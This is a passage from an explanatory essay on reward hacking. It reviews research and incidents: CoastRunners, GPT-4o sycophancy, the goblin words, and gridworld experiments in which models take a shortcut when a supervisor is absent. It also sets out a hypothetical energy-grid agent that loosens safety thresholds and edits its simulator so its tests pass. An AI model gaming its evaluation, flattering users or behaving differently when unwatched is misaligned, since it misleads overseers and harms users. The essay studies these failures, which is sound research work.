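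Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. In the first, the robot leaves unchanged every attribute that the proxy omits, so raising the proxy can only help the person. It is hard, though, to make a robot leave alone many things that nobody listed. In the second, the person keeps updating the objective so that it always includes what they currently care about most. This works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. But if the robot might take any action that raises the proxy, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately.

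### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

The rise and fall in the recommender example is calculated, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the same rise and fall in language models of the GPT-3 generation. The paper studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict the comparisons, and the language model then learns to score well on the reward model.

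Collecting enough human comparisons would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, judged 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on nine-tenths of these judgements and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold model's scores for its answers changed.

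The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept going up. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far training had moved the language model's answers from where they started. Their distance $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

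$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The formula puts the peak at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. At about 2.7 times that distance, all the improvement has gone. A slightly different curve fitted when they picked the best of many answers instead of training the model, and it correctly predicted results well beyond the range they had used to choose it.

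Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion, which fits premise 2 less well. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, so a larger difference in capability might still matter.

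Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers might always be better in the data used to train a reward model, which would then keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping. Noise alone cannot explain the fall, because under regressional Goodhart with well-behaved errors the gold score would keep rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues think their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, and warn that the curves might not hold for models capable of it.

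They also tested a common remedy, a penalty for moving away from the original model. In their set-up it worked like stopping early, since the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without the penalty. Collecting fresh comparisons during training should help more. If the coefficients stay constant, retraining the reward model over $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. These results don't cover the gap between the gold model and what people want.

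Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) later used a similar set-up in *Correlated Proxies*, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Unrestricted training on the proxy lowered the score from the larger model from 16.4 to 9.2. They did not train on the larger model directly because they found that a language model could exploit it too with enough optimisation.

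Automatic graders such as unit tests and mathematics checkers have the same weakness, as Wang, Tian and colleagues argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). A grader that checks only the final answer gives the same score to a careful derivation and a lucky guess with made-up reasoning, and strong optimisation favours whichever is easier to produce. They propose this as a general hypothesis about evaluators, which compress many features of an answer into one score. The hypothesis is plausible, but they do not prove it.

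### Unmeasured qualities get less effort

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer a proof that any optimised AI agent will put too little effort into qualities its evaluation does not cover, whatever alignment method its developers use. They adapt a 1991 economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure.

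A task in their model has $N$ qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and security, and the evaluation measures $K < N$ of them. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among all $N$. Effort $e_i$ on quality $i$ produces $g_i(e_i)$, with diminishing returns. The person values quality $i$ with weight $w_i$, and the evaluation rewards each measured quality with weight $r_i$.

Everything turns on a parameter $\lambda$, the share of the agent's behaviour that the evaluation drives. The rest follows the person's own values. The agent acts as if it gave quality $i$ the weight

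$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers it,} \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

The proof then takes four steps:

1. The best division of effort makes the last bit of effort equally valuable everywhere, so $w_i\, g_i'(e_i)$ is the same for every quality. If it were not, moving effort from one quality to another would help.
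2. The agent does the same with its own weights, so it equalises $\tilde w_i\, g_i'(e_i)$.
3. Compared with the person's weights, the agent shrinks every unmeasured quality by a factor of $1-\lambda$. For a measured quality, the factor is $1-\lambda+\lambda r_i/w_i$, which is larger.
4. Total effort is fixed, so the unmeasured qualities lose out. If they received more effort than in the best division, the measured ones would have to receive more as well, and the total would exceed the budget. Since there is only one best division, the person ends up with less value.

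Take two qualities that the person values equally, with only the first measured. Let output be the square root of effort, the total effort 1, and all the weights 1. The agent's weights are then 1 and $1-\lambda$. Equalising marginal returns gives

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{e_1}} = \frac{1-\lambda}{2\sqrt{e_2}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{e_2}{e_1} = (1-\lambda)^2.$$

| $\lambda$ | Effort on measured quality | Effort on unmeasured quality | Value to the person |
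|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.09 |

When the evaluation drives a tenth of the agent's behaviour, the person loses about 0.1% of the value. The loss rises to 5% at one half and 23% at nine tenths. The theorem guarantees some loss for any $\lambda$ above zero, but the loss can be too small to notice.

Wang and Huang call $\lambda$ the alignment gap and require it to lie strictly between 0 and 1. The distortion vanishes at $\lambda = 0$, so their theorem assumes imperfect alignment and does not show that a perfectly aligned agent would game its evaluation. They defend the assumption by arguing that alignment training could not work if agents did not respond to evaluation. But an agent might respond to feedback during training, learn from it what people want, and afterwards pursue that without caring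 about the score.

The model also leaves out agents that honestly misunderstand the goal. Wang and Huang suggest estimating $\lambda$ by comparing what an agent does with and without evaluation. A cleaner who believes the client only cares about visible mess would fill the cupboard either way, so the cleaner's estimated $\lambda$ would be zero. The theorem assumes the agent knows the weights $w_i$, but this cleaner is wrong about them.

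### More tools, less coverage

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as agents get more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality, namely whether the agent used it properly. Pairs of tools can add more, such as whether the agent passed the output of one correctly to the other. If a fraction $a$ of all pairs interact in this way, $T$ tools bring at least

$$N(T) = T + a\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

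qualities. Suppose that a tenth of the pairs interact and that developers measure one quality per tool. With 10 tools there are 14.5 qualities on average, and the evaluation covers 69% of them. With 100 tools there are 595, and coverage falls to 17%. To keep up, developers would have to increase their spending on evaluation with the square of the number of tools.

The counting is right, but coverage is a poor guide to how much an agent will distort its work. It counts all qualities equally, and many of the 495 interactions between 100 tools might hardly matter. Effort on one quality also often improves another, which Wang and Huang acknowledge would weaken the effect.

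They also anticipate the suggestion that one grader could judge the whole result. They argue that a single score measures only one dimension, so it would cover very little of the result. But if the person in the two-quality example paid the agent according to the sum of both qualities, the score would cause no distortion. Distortion depends on whether the score moves with the true value, and a single number can do that.

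Their claim that distortion grows without bound also assumes that less coverage means more distortion, which they do not prove and which is not always true. In a version of the example with a third quality and $\lambda = 0.5$, the person gets 1.63 out of a possible 1.73 if the evaluation measures only the first quality. If it also measures the second but weights it ten times too heavily, coverage doubles but the value falls to 1.25.

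Wang and Huang's argument implies that the same model should do worse on unmeasured qualities when it has more tools. They leave testing this prediction to future work.

### Very capable agents with a fixed objective

Marklund and colleagues ask when a flawed objective leads to catastrophe. Their agent optimises a proxy that the designer fixed in advance and that scores only outcomes, not how the agent achieves them. In their energy-grid example, the proxy depends on the number of power cuts and whether the agent's code passes simulated tests. Most cuts happen because safety systems shut equipment down, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes reduce the number of cuts but raise the risk of a huge blackout.

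One definition of catastrophe compares two agents. An agent that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes is useless but fairly harmless, like a humanoid robot that falls over because its neural network is untrained. An agent that understands the world perfectly but pursues a random objective is much more dangerous, because it has the skill to rearrange the world into something nobody wants. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold somewhere between the values of the outcomes these two agents would produce.

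Marklund and colleagues prove that to keep a highly capable agent above the threshold, the proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about what the designer wants. In bits, this is at least

$$\frac{1}{p} \times D(V^\dagger \,\|\, \varepsilon).$$

Here $V^\dagger$ is the threshold, and $\varepsilon$ is slightly above the value of pursuing a random objective. $D$ is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $\varepsilon$. It grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and roughly reflects how much information it takes to pick out one safe outcome. The number $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome. If $p$ is small, the designer needs a long list of alternatives in case the agent cannot reach the first choice. For the energy grid, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes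 and the list might need millions or billions of them.

Whether the requirement is prohibitive depends on these numbers. With a threshold of 0.5, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 and a $p$ of one in a million, the formula gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. The requirement becomes enormous only if safe outcomes are an astronomically small share of all outcomes, or if any given outcome is far harder to reach than in this example.

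The proof also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement may remain just as large. But the groups are still independent of one another. Human preferences have far more structure, and an agent that understood some of it could infer a lot from a little information.

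Their other main result concerns an agent with limited capability, which balances the proxy against staying close to the harmless, uninformed behaviour. Under little optimisation pressure, the agent uses the proxy only to choose among things it might have done anyway, and it cannot reach extreme strategies. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designer provides, some proxy and some level of pressure will do better than the uninformed behaviour. The only condition is that some uninformed policies are better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It guarantees that a useful proxy exists, but not that every flawed proxy is useful, and it does not specify how much pressure is right.

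Both results describe an agent that treats a fixed proxy as its whole purpose, which is alignment in the sense of faithfulness to an objective. An intent-aligned agent, by contrast, would ask before loosening a safety threshold on an energy grid. Marklund and colleagues also leave open what happens with models whose weights developers freeze before release, since these no longer explicitly optimise anything.

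### Stopping in time

One objection is that people choose proxies because they work reasonably well, and perhaps they keep working as long as nobody optimises them too hard. Laidlaw and colleagues formalise this idea using a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. They call something a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters, and they call a proxy hackable only if optimising it fully leads to a lower true reward than the base policy earns.

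This definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, under which a single bad comparison between policies makes a proxy hackable. Designers can also meet it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for example, proves that its method produces a corrected proxy that is not hackable in this sense.

In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, the true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speeds are associated with shorter commutes. When an agent controlling some of the cars optimised average speed, it used them to block the slip roads, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely and everyone else waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation was based on driving that didn't include it.

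Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true improvement. Let $r$ be the correlation, and measure all gains in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy has moved into situations that are rare under the base policy. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a $\chi^2$ of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the agent had to move so far for the same proxy gain that $\chi^2$ reached 4, the formula would allow a loss of 0.25. A better proxy can therefore take more optimisation before the guarantee runs out.

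They trained agents in five settings, with and without a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | Proxy with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
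| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Unrestricted optimisation produced worse results than the base policy in all five settings, as premise 2 predicts, but optimising the same proxies with the right penalty improved results in all five. So premise 2 is true of strong optimisation, while moderate optimisation of a decent proxy can be a good way to get what people want.

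It is hard to know how much optimisation is too much. The results in the table use the type and strength of penalty that scored best on the true reward, which a designer normally can't observe. The theorem suggests a penalty strength, but calculating it requires knowing the proxy's correlation with the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that it is hard to guarantee any improvement in general.

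Staying close to a base policy suits tasks where ordinary behaviour is already fairly good, such as driving. But as Marklund and colleagues point out, much of the hope for advanced AI is that it will do things people do not know how to do, like curing cancer. A developer who wants that has a reason to let the agent move far from anything people have tried, where a proxy is least reliable.

The usual penalty for language models may also be the wrong kind for agents. It compares the probabilities of individual responses, which is enough when the model gives a single answer, but small differences add up over many steps. In the insulin simulation, a policy that tended to give slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy by this measure, yet the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the situations the agent reaches, instead of in its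 individual actions, worked much better there. Laidlaw and colleagues expected this difference to matter for language models once developers began training them over many turns and with tools.

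## Objectives that reward the wrong thing

An agent playing a racing game, a hospital's software and a chatbot can all go wrong for much the same reason. The designer chose a score that usually rises with progress towards the goal, and the system scored well in cases where a higher score does not mean more progress. The flaw can lie in how the designer rewards progress, in what the designer measures, or in the human judgements used to learn a reward.

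### Paying for progress

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game, and most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for completing the course. OpenAI used it in an internal benchmark and trained an agent to maximise the score, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more on average than human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

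OpenAI suggested several remedies but did not report trying any of them on the boat. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the race. People could rate its attempts, and OpenAI thought very little of this feedback might have been enough. Or the agent could learn the usual goal of racing games from many examples. But if most games penalize driving off the road only lightly, the agent might conclude that it hardly matters in a setting where it is dangerous.

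In an older case, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). In their first experiments, the agent earned reward whenever it headed for the goal, and riding in the opposite direction cost it nothing. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on one half of each circle and losing none on the other.

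Reward shaping gives an agent extra reward for steps on the way to a goal. Designers use it because an agent that starts by acting at random may never reach the goal, and then a reward for reaching it teaches the agent nothing. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) uses a miniature bicycle problem to show how shaping goes wrong. The road has four positions, with the goal just past the fourth. Each move along the road loses the agent 1 point, and the move into the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every forward move.

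| | Original reward | Bonus for moving forward | Bonus based on potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One move back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| The move into the goal | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Whole trip, straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One move forward and one back | −2 | +1 | −2 |

With the simple bonus, the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back. After 107 of these detours, it has earned more than it would by going straight to the goal, and it can continue for as long as the designer allows. A larger reward at the goal would only increase the number of detours needed to exceed it.

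### Why potentials cancel round a loop

The last column of the table uses a remedy from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is roughly how promising it is to be there. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, gives the goal 9 as well, and sets $\gamma$ to 1. Moving forward earns 3 extra points, as before, but moving back now costs 3.

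On any loop through states $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$ and back to $s_1$, the extra reward without discounting is

$$[\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_n)] = 0.$$

Each potential is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. The bicycle can still ride in circles, but it receives only the original penalty for its moves.

The same cancellation shows why the best policy stays the same. Over $T$ steps, the discounted extra reward adds up to

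$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials have a limit, the first term goes to zero as $T$ grows. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking does not change. In the bicycle problem, which has no discounting, every trip that reaches the goal earns exactly 9 extra points, however the bicycle gets there. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse result, that potentials are the only kind of shaping certain to leave the best policy unchanged when the designer knows nothing about the environment in advance.

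The guarantee covers only the extra reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward that was not based on potentials, which explains why circling earned reward. But the game scored only the targets. If OpenAI had made the target rewards potential-based, the boat would have had no incentive to circle or to finish, so someone would still have had to add a reward for finishing.

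Many designers do without the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler, direct shaping. A designer who knows roughly what good behaviour looks like may find it easier to reward that behaviour than to assign a potential to every possible state.

### A brick measured from the wrong point

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes the simulated robot arm that flipped a Lego block. The task was to pick up one brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. When the researchers rewarded only a finished stack, the arm learned nothing useful from ordinary starting positions, so they added smaller rewards for reaching and grasping the brick.

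A program cannot directly check whether a hand has a good grip, so Popov and colleagues used the brick's height above the table as a proxy for grasping. In one version of the reward, they calculated this height from the wrong point on the brick. Turning the brick over raised that point, so the arm earned the grasping reward without grasping the brick. The flaw was a bad measurement in a reward for an intermediate step, so this case also partly resembles the bicycle example.

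They ran into other failures while designing the reward. Sometimes the arm learned a grip that made stacking impossible. Sometimes it held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. With the reward values they published, holding on earned less than stacking. An attempt had 150 steps, and a held brick earned at most 0.5 per step, or 75 in total, whereas controllers that stacked reliably earned more than 100. But the arm had to give up reward briefly to stack the brick, and its learning algorithm did not always learn to do that.

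With carefully chosen intermediate rewards, the trained arm eventually stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 random starts. Popov and colleagues also found that they could avoid most of this reward design by starting some attempts part-way through a successful run by a controller they had already trained. The arm was then often close to finishing, so a plain reward for a finished stack was enough. This removes the faulty proxy for grasping, but the designer first needs a controller or a person who can do at least part of the task.

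### Cost as a stand-in for need

Flawed measurements also affect systems that make decisions about people. Hospitals and insurers in the United States use software to pick patients for extra-care programmes, which are intended for the people with the greatest health needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

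Cost was a flawed proxy for illness. Although sick people generally cost more to treat, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The software predicted costs well for both groups, so it gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

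Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to change what the software predicted. The new version combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. Better predictions of cost would not have helped, since the original software already predicted cost well. Its accurate predictions reproduced a gap between cost and need that was already in the records, without any search for a loophole like the boat's.

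A medical case with the opposite flaw shows why it helps to check the training target. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes image classifiers that learned to identify pneumonia partly by recognising scans from hospitals where it was common. They did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero calls this reward hacking, but the developers had chosen the right target, which was whether the patient had pneumonia. The classifiers relied on a clue that happened to work in the training data, so this looks more like the agent that learned to run right instead of fetching the coin.

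### Engagement and what users want

Recommender systems choose which videos or posts to show someone. Their operators may want people to find the service worthwhile, but clicks, viewing time and replies are much easier to count. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) explained that ranking videos by clicks tends to promote deceptive ones that viewers soon abandon. YouTube therefore ranked them by expected watch time. This fixed that problem, but it still rewarded videos that people keep watching and later regret.

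*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed to test how far engagement departs from what users say they want. The engagement-based ranking showed people more posts that were angry and hostile to political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking by users' stated preferences, which are also a proxy, reduced the angry and hostile content, but may have done so partly by showing people more posts from their own side.

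Researchers disagree more about whether engagement ranking changes people's politics. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. They also saw more content from untrustworthy sources, so the usual ranking had some benefit. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did find an effect in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). Showing people fewer hostile posts for ten days made their feelings towards the other party about two points warmer on a 100-point scale.

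These studies changed different things, so their results do not contradict each other. A chronological feed removes the engagement ranking but can still contain many hostile posts. There is fairly good evidence that engagement differs from what users want, but the claim that optimising for engagement has made whole societies more polarised needs much more support than a small shift in feelings over ten days.

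### Learning the reward from people

If writing down a good reward is so hard, a program could instead learn it from human comparisons, as in the experiments behind the over-optimisation curves. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) did this for simulated robots and video games, using pairs of short clips. The program fits a reward function $\hat r$ so that the chance of a person preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

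$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}},$$

where $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the total fitted rewards in the two clips. If they are equal, the person should pick either one half the time. If the first is higher by 2, the person should pick it about 88% of the time. People go on comparing new clips while the agent trains.

Learning from human preferences can capture goals that are easy to recognise but hard to describe. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Writing a reward function by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

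In another task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover in front of the object, where from the camera's viewpoint it seemed to have a grip. The evaluators rewarded this because they were judging from a flat video and could not see how far away the hand was. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people estimate depth, without changing the intended goal or the learning algorithm.

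This repair works when evaluators know what a good result looks like and only need to see the result properly. Many chatbot answers are harder to judge. A user may not know whether medical or financial advice is sound, but they know whether they enjoyed reading it.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The reward was meant to make the assistant more helpful, but people sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

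OpenAI's checks before release also used proxies. The new version's results looked good on standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update. It began to withdraw the update three days later. It also said it would add sycophancy tests and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* cites the sycophancy of OpenAI's chat models as a sign that reward hacking persists despite many proposed remedies.

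### The goblins

A less serious case shows how small a flaw in a learned reward can be. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a feature that let users choose the model's personality from options that included "Nerdy".

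OpenAI trained ChatGPT's Nerdy personality with a reward signal meant to favour a playful and enthusiastic tone, but the signal also favoured metaphors involving creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the signal tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problems without either word. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times the rate per answer in the rest of ChatGPT.

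OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, but during training the model also mentioned the creatures more often with the personality off, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as training examples for later models. A search of the training data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, but most of those were legitimate.

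In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the faulty reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI relied on an instruction in its coding tool. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction told the model never to mention "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant to the request.

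An occasional mention of a goblin does little harm and is easy to count. If the same reward had favoured a slightly overconfident tone, nobody could have found it by searching for a word. The case also shows that correcting a reward may not undo what a model has learned from it, particularly once the model's answers have been used to train later models.

### Language models in the gridworlds

OpenAI had to reconstruct what happened. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, published in June 2026, instead tested language models on puzzles where the flaw is known in advance. The puzzles came from the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grids that DeepMind researchers designed in 2017. Several have an observed reward, which the agent is trained on, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wants.

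In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to drive laps around a small track. The agent gets observed reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can also earn this reward by stepping on and off a single arrow. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile that the agent should avoid, but the observed reward penalizes crossing it only when a supervisor is present. In Tomato Watering, the agent can water tomatoes or use a bucket that makes them all look watered.

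The study first tested four models from 2025 without training them on the puzzles. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 in observed reward on the tomato puzzle and 3.4 in hidden reward. In Boat Race, it sometimes got stuck moving back and forth between two tiles. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, drove proper laps and averaged 48.4 in hidden reward, compared with 12.7 for GPT-5-mini. All four models took the shortcut in Absent Supervisor whether or not the supervisor was there.

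The study calls this specification gaming, but the prompts make that hard to judge. They showed each model the grid and its possible moves but left out the goal, the reward and the safety rules, so a model that steps back and forth may not know what it is supposed to do. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0. The researchers stress that it still did worse than the Thinking version, which had not been told the goal. But that one-sentence instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models, and the rest could be a difference in skill.

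The same problem affects good results. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well on a puzzle that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off. Its written reasoning showed that it walked into the tile that switches it off because it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect.

The training experiments are more informative because the observed reward directly shaped the models' behaviour. The researchers trained four Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters) on four of the puzzles. The table gives average rewards for the two larger models on the puzzles with a hidden reward.

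| Puzzle and model | Observed, before | Observed, after | Hidden, before | Hidden, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion | −50 | about 25 | −56 | about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | −63 | about 40 | −63 | about 25 |
| Boat Race, 7 billion | −24 | about 22 | −23 | about 0 |
| Boat Race, 14 billion | −35 | about 22 | −29 | about 0 |

The figures for the 7-billion model after training on Absent Supervisor come from the two of three runs that learned the task, and the 14-billion runs on these puzzles stopped before training had settled. Training opened a clear gap between the two rewards in every row, including those for larger models. The hidden reward also rose in every row compared with the untrained models, although the study concludes that training fails to improve it. The untrained models did very poorly on these puzzles, and training on a flawed reward made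 them better at part of what the designer wanted.

The researchers then tried several fixes. They gave the training algorithm more detailed information about which steps had helped, prompted the model to explore and to question the obvious move, and let it see its last ten steps instead of two. They also rewarded more varied output, but this did not stop the exploits at a low setting and made the model incoherent at a high one. The exploration prompt delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it.

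They blame poor exploration, arguing that the models could read the grid well enough to find a decent reward at once and so never discovered the safe behaviour. This is probably part of the cause, but finding the safe behaviour would not have been enough. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more observed reward whenever the supervisor is away, so an agent that tried both routes would still have a reason to prefer the shortcut. In Boat Race, the trained models earned about 22 by stepping on and off an arrow, while the untrained Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24 by driving laps, so the observed reward barely distinguishes the two behaviours. Every fix changed how the models searched or learned without changing what was rewarded.

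### Agents that never meant well

None of the early cases involved an agent trying to help anyone, since nobody had trained the boat, the bicycle or the robot arm to care what people wanted. Rogero says such agents found high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident, and training then reinforced it. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* draws the same contrast with recent models, which often reason about how they are being evaluated. The early cases are good evidence that objectives are often wrong and that optimisation finds the errors, but they provide no evidence about whether good intentions would have helped.

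In some of these cases, good intentions and ordinary knowledge would probably have prevented the gaming. People who play CoastRunners can see that targets earn points, but nearly all try to finish the race anyway because they know what a race is. A language model has this knowledge too, so an intent-aligned agent built on one should finish the race or ask whether the score matters more.

But if a developer trains a model on the score, rewarding it for hitting targets over thousands of races, the algorithm will reinforce circling regardless of what the model understood at the start. GPT-4o could presumably have explained why flattery is bad advice, but it still became more flattering. It had also been through alignment training, and the faulty ratings were part of that training, so alignment training can itself have a flawed objective.

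Some of these episodes fit a well-meaning model better than others. An assistant that praises a bad plan because praise gets good ratings is not doing what the user wants, unless it sincerely mistakes approval for help. For GPT-4o, the simplest reading is that a bad reward made the model less aligned. The goblins are more compatible with good intentions, since a model could try hard to answer a question, succeed, and still mention goblins out of habit.

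The gridworld study comes closer to a controlled test, but its trained models never learned what the designer wanted, so they could not try to do it. The obvious next experiment is to tell a model the goal of Boat Race, check that it drives laps, and then train it on the flawed reward. If it kept driving laps, that would suggest that understanding the goal can protect a model against a bad reward. The result would be stronger if stepping on and off the arrow earned clearly more reward than driving laps, since in the existing puzzle the two earn almost the same.

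## Environments that leave an unintended route open

The boat in CoastRunners had the wrong objective, but an agent can also game a task whose objective is reasonable. For example, researchers who breed simulated creatures for fast swimming reward the speed they want, but a creature can still exploit a bug in the simulated water. Tasks for language-model agents have more complex environments, which may include files, tests, a network connection and a record of earlier versions of the code. Any of these can give an agent a way to score without doing the work.

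### Bugs in simulated physics

An evolutionary algorithm scores many candidate designs, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose algorithms had surprised them.

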